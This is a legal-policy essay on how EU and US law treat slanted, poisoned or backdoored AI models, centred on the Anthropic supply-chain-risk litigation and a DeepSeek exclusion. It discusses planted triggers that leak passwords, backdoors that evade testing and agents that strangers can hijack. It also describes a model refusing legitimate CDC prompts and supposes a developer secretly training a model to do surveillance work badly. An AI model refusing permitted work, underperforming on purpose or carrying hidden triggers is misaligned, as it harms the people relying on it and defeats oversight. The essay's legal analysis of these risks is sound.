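The EU's AI Act has no general rule against slanted models, but Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to influence people. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that several conditions must all be met. The system must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by making it appreciably harder for them to make an informed decision. People must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely.

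The ban doesn't require proof that a person intended to deceive. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the words "with the objective, or the effect", so the effect alone can be enough. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, likewise reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as not requiring human intent to deceive. This is a major difference from the computer crime laws, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully" in the ban. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission's guidance isn't binding, so a court could interpret that word more strictly.

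Lamerton and Roger's model, which encouraged extremists to commit political violence, would probably break this ban if someone released it in the EU. The shopping assistant that favours Alder only when a customer has a payment card on file is deceptive, but buying a slightly worse kettle hardly counts as significant harm. A chatbot that openly praises a government will usually fall outside the ban before the question of harm arises, because open praise is not a manipulative technique. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

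### Separate duties on poisoning and biased data

The AI Act addresses bias and data poisoning separately, with duties that apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. Article 15 requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning and against tampering with pre-trained components.

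Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". This covers an outsider who poisons a developer's data, but a developer that plants a trigger in its own model is not a third party. Article 15 mentions bias only where a system keeps learning after release and its own biased output could affect what it learns next.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law also gives companies more legal room to process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

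| Provision | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, manipulation | All AI systems within the act | 2 February 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2025 |
| Article 10, biased data | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 15, poisoning | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A voting guide built to steer users towards one party could therefore fall under Articles 10 and 15 from December 2027. The library's chatbot probably wouldn't, because the library intends it to answer general questions.

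### Slanted models as speech

A US law against slanted models would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A newspaper's right to praise a government is well established, but it is less clear whether the same protection covers software and its output.

The early cases concerned source code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a government licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the source code was protected expression, because cryptographers use it to communicate ideas. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules, so the case set no binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code was protected.

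This reasoning helps the publisher of a readable script more than the publisher of a model. People can't read a model's weights, and the Bernstein judges expressly left open the status of code that only machines can read. But researchers exchange weights to study them, and a model's output can express a view when someone runs it.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing the program. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it conveyed, so the government had to meet a less demanding standard.

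Developers of slanted models have a better precedent in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social networks moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, and that a government may not interfere just because it wants a better balance of views. A developer that decides which answers to reward during training can argue that it is making a similar editorial choice.

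The comparison is weaker if nobody chose the slant. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. A developer that tells its raters to favour a party has a clearer claim to free-speech protection than one whose model absorbed propaganda from the web without the developer's knowledge. But protecting only deliberate slant would have the odd effect of giving a developer that planned the slant more protection than a careless one.

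In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother continue suing Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot heavily. Conway was not ready to rule so early in the case that the chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The same month, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because OpenAI warned users that answers could be wrong.

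Users' right to receive speech could matter most for foreign models, because a foreign company operating abroad generally has no First Amendment rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" sent from abroad. An American who wants to read a Chinese model's praise of Beijing could make a similar argument.

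### When the output does something

The usual reply is that free speech doesn't protect harmful functions. A password leak written in polite English is still a leak, and its author can't defend it as an opinion. *Corley* supports this reply, and so does *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok to leave Chinese ownership or stop operating in the United States. The government had warned of both data collection and hidden manipulation of content, but the judges relied on data collection, which let them apply the less demanding standard.

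This reply clearly covers the first two models, which steal data. It doesn't justify banning the third model, which is only known to produce opinions and influence readers, as newspapers do. If any effect on readers counted as a function, the government could regulate every political book as a device for changing votes.

Insecure code is harder to classify because it is text that a computer can run. If a developer deliberately trained its model to write weaker code for Tibetan groups, Corley suggests that a court could consider what the code does, and the developer's view of Tibet would be no defence. If the model instead wrote secure code with a comment praising the Chinese government, only the comment would be an opinion.

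The chatbot that praises a party only in the week before an election produces only opinions, but the trigger for them is hidden. US courts have often upheld laws that require sellers to disclose plain facts about their products, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A law requiring the chatbot's supplier to tell the library about the trigger would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring the chatbot to praise both parties equally.

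## Governments that exclude a model as a supply-chain risk

A government that can't prosecute a model's maker or ban the model's opinions can still refuse to buy it, and an ordinary refusal needs no special law. The US government can go further and exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. An exclusion can bind contractors as well as agencies, and it shows other customers that the government considers the product dangerous. Two statutes define "supply-chain risk", and judges disagree about how much malice the newer one requires.

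### What the two definitions require

The newer definition comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is now in section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design, production, operation or maintenance. The person must do this so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it.

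The older definition, in section 3252 of Title 10, comes from the 2011 defence authorisation act. It applies only to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes it in full.

| Element | Section 4713 | Section 3252 | Does the wording require malice? |
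|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any person | An adversary | "Adversary" implies hostility, "any person" doesn't |
| First act | Sabotage | Sabotage | Yes, in the ordinary meaning |
| Second act | Maliciously introducing unwanted function | The same | Yes, expressly |
| Third act | Extracting data | Not listed | No |
| Catch-all | Otherwise manipulating | Otherwise subverting | "Subvert" implies it, "manipulate" is disputed |
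| Result | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade | No |

If a government agency used the accounting firm's model, the planted password leak would easily meet both definitions. The newer definition also covers some risks the developer didn't intend, because the "person" who extracts the data doesn't have to be the supplier. A model that strangers can easily hijack may therefore be a supply-chain risk even if its developer wants to fix the flaw.

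The phrase "otherwise manipulate" is the hardest to interpret. Section 4713 puts "maliciously" before only one of the four acts, which suggests that Congress left it out of the others on purpose. But lawyers also interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by looking at the items before it. A courtroom sign that bans "knives, guns and other objects" probably doesn't ban umbrellas. Under that approach, "otherwise manipulate" means something like sabotage.

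Long before the current dispute, when the Pentagon was writing its rules for the older statute, one respondent asked it to recognise that malicious threats are "just one class of threat", according to DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*. The Pentagon's definition still follows the statute's wording, including "adversary" and "maliciously".

Section 4713 has procedural limits that partly make up for its breadth. Two senior officials must recommend the exclusion, and the supplier then has 30 days to respond. The agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In an urgent case, the agency can act first and hear the supplier afterwards. The agency can't exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely for being foreign-owned.

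### The order against DeepSeek

Section 4713 lets an agency control its own purchases, while the 2018 act also provides for orders that contractors across the government must follow. National Law Review reports that the first such order appeared in September 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. The order gives no reason, as LexBlog points out, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem was the software's behaviour, its handling of data or the company's owners.

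An order dated 24 July 2026 removes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The government published it on 20 October, almost three months later.

How far such a removal needs to go depends on the reason for it. If the concern is data, DeepSeek's own app is the obvious target, because whatever an official types into it goes to the company's servers. That would be true even if the app's answers were perfectly balanced. But an agency can also run DeepSeek's open weights on its own computers, where prompts don't normally go to DeepSeek. Removing that copy would require another reason, such as how easily attackers hijacked DeepSeek's agents in CAISI's tests, or a suspicion that the model might try to upload data without being asked, as Qwen did.

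The table applies four possible reasons for exclusion to three ways of using a DeepSeek model, including the use of R1 1776, the version Perplexity retrained to remove censorship.

| Possible reason | DeepSeek's app | Weights on an agency's computers | R1 1776 on an agency's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach DeepSeek | Yes | No | No |
| Strangers can hijack agents | Measured in 2025 models | Measured in 2025 models | Needs its own test |
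| Developer may have planted a trigger | Possible | Possible | Possible, since retraining may not remove it |
| Chinese ownership | Yes | Of the developer | Of the original developer, but not of Perplexity |

Third-party products raise the same issue. The act covers software and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology, which is broad enough to include an American company's help-desk tool that runs a DeepSeek model. An agency can also direct a contractor to exclude a particular subcontractor. This broad coverage makes sense if the weights themselves may be dangerous, but if the only concern is where prompts go, it would exclude some products that send nothing to DeepSeek.

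The party narratives in DeepSeek's answers are the weakest ground for excluding the model. They don't extract data or stop a computer from working, so they could qualify only as manipulation in a broad sense.

### Two limits in Anthropic's contract

That broad sense became important in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to the undisputed facts in the California ruling, US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the department always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While these limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

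The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. They don't strictly contradict each other, though, since a government can depend on a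 supplier it distrusts.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to contractors. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both statutes, and the department began removing Claude from its systems, with 180 days to finish.

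The department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that it might have backdoors or biases that the department couldn't see. He said the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, criticised the department in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

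Michael also said that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He explained in a later declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The California judge, Rita Lin, described this as an offer to permit exceptions. But a commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during a battle, even if the supplier was willing to grant exceptions.

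Lawfare reports that the government is also concerned that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products. This is more serious than a dispute over contract terms, because the department knows about a contractual limit and can argue about it, whereas a secret refusal in the weights could appear without warning during an operation.

The government's best example of a model obstructing official work was Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for government, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. The incident still shows that a developer's safety choices can interfere with legitimate government work, which is a good reason to test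 a model before relying on it.

### The California ruling

Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin ruled on the older statute, section 3252, on 27 August 2026. She held that it is aimed at covert acts, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms", and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

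The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic, which said it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government submitted nothing to rebut this. In March Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but by the time of the August ruling the government was instead relying on the risk that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update.

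Research on backdoors partly supports this second fear. The department and its contractors test each new version of Claude, but a well-designed backdoor can stay dormant through testing. Any developer could plant one, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It therefore needed a reason to think Anthropic in particular would do it. Its reason was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism and its position in the negotiations. Lin found no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage.

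She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The department had not properly considered less intrusive measures. Its own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company.

On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The email is particularly awkward for the government because a new contract would hardly have reassured a department that really thought Anthropic might sabotage its software with a poisoned update. A defender of the department could reply that the contract terms were the risk, so better terms would have removed it, but that reply undermines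 the claim that the department feared sabotage.

Lin's ruling doesn't require the department to use Claude. She wrote that the department is free to choose another supplier and that her order wouldn't stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the department from the start, and in April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

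On 25 September, two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design. They also found that the department had "ample support" for treating further use of Claude as a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

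The majority relied on dictionary definitions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that they took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition involves a bad motive or secrecy. The majority described the test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but it gives page numbers for these passages.

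Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point, concluding that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor is "not only a risk but a certainty" as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

The majority's best textual point is that Congress could have copied the older statute in 2018 but chose broader words, replacing "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". But Congress could have wanted to cover criminals and disloyal employees, who may not be adversaries in the military sense, without covering a supplier's published terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's description of the threats it had in mind conflicts with the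 dictionary reading.

That reading is also too broad, and Henderson's is better. Every AI developer skilfully arranges its model's design to control how the model works, since that is the purpose of training. If this counts as manipulation, every model meets that part of the definition, and the outcome depends on whether officials consider the risk significant and an exclusion necessary. Those requirements set some limits, but they are weak if judges defer heavily to the department on national security, as the majority did.

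The California and Washington rulings don't necessarily conflict on what a supply-chain risk is, because they interpret different words. Anthropic has a stronger argument under "adversary" and "subvert" than under "any person" and "manipulate". The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found unlawful retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits" that the act or the Constitution placed on his authority.

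Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The department had used the urgent procedure, which allows it to hear the supplier later. It upheld its own decision in June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

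The court had not decided on the rehearing request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. These cases show that a reversal is possible, but it is hard to judge the odds from them without knowing how many similar requests the court turned down.

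### One label for different risks

The D.C. Circuit's reading means the "supply-chain risk" label can cover both a suspected flow of data to a foreign state and a limit that an American supplier states openly in its contract. The table compares the two readings of section 4713, assuming that a federal agency uses the model and the other legal requirements are met.

| Case | Henderson's reading | The majority's reading |
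|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger that leaks passwords | Covered | Covered |
| App that sends officials' prompts to a company in China | Covered if someone might use the data for spying | Covered if someone might use the data for spying |
| Anthropic's two contract limits | Not covered | Covered |
| Chatbot that openly favours one party | Not covered | Arguable, as manipulation of the design |

The main argument for a broad definition is that a buyer shouldn't have to wait for sabotage. A hospital wouldn't wait for a power cut before replacing a generator supplier that had reserved the right to decide which wards got electricity. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute,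 had filed a brief supporting the department.

An agency wouldn't need the majority's broad reading to exclude a model when nobody can establish intent, though that reading would also help. If investigators found a data leak in a model's weights, they might never learn whether someone had planted it, and an agency would be foolish to keep using the model while they tried to find out. The list includes extracting data without mentioning malice. And because the statute concerns risks, even Henderson's reading would require only a risk that someone may act maliciously, not proof that anyone has.

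The hospital example shows only why a buyer might choose another supplier. Suppose the department thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that one developer will corrupt an update, and a one in 10,000 chance that an equally good competitor will. It can sensibly choose the competitor, since a corrupted update could kill people. But the first developer is still 99.9% likely to be honest, and the department can avoid using it without publicly labelling it a security threat.

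Anthropic's lawyer made the same distinction in May, saying that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department argued in the California case that declining to buy Claude wouldn't keep it out of products that other contractors supply. A contractor could indeed build Claude into a weapons system without the department's choosing it. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already include ways to deal with risky subcontractors. The department could also write an "all lawful uses" requirement into its contracts and make contractors apply it to the AI models they use.

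The main argument against breadth is that it lets a government label a supplier a security risk over a disagreement. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that reinstating the measures Lin blocked would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The estimate is Anthropic's own. Those measures also included the order against all commercial dealings, so the designation under section 4713 would presumably cost it less. But other suppliers can see that objecting to the government's terms may cost them far more than one contract.

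A broad definition could also cover political slant. An agency that disliked a model's answers might call the developer's choice of training examples a manipulation of the design. But it would still have to connect the slant to national security, and the contract terms that the "woke AI" order requires already give it a more suitable remedy.

The label may also discourage honesty. Anthropic told the department which uses it objected to, and the department treated those objections as evidence of risk. Another developer with the same objections could sign the "all lawful uses" clause and secretly train its model to do surveillance work badly. That would be sabotage under any reading of the statute, but the department would be much less likely to discover it.
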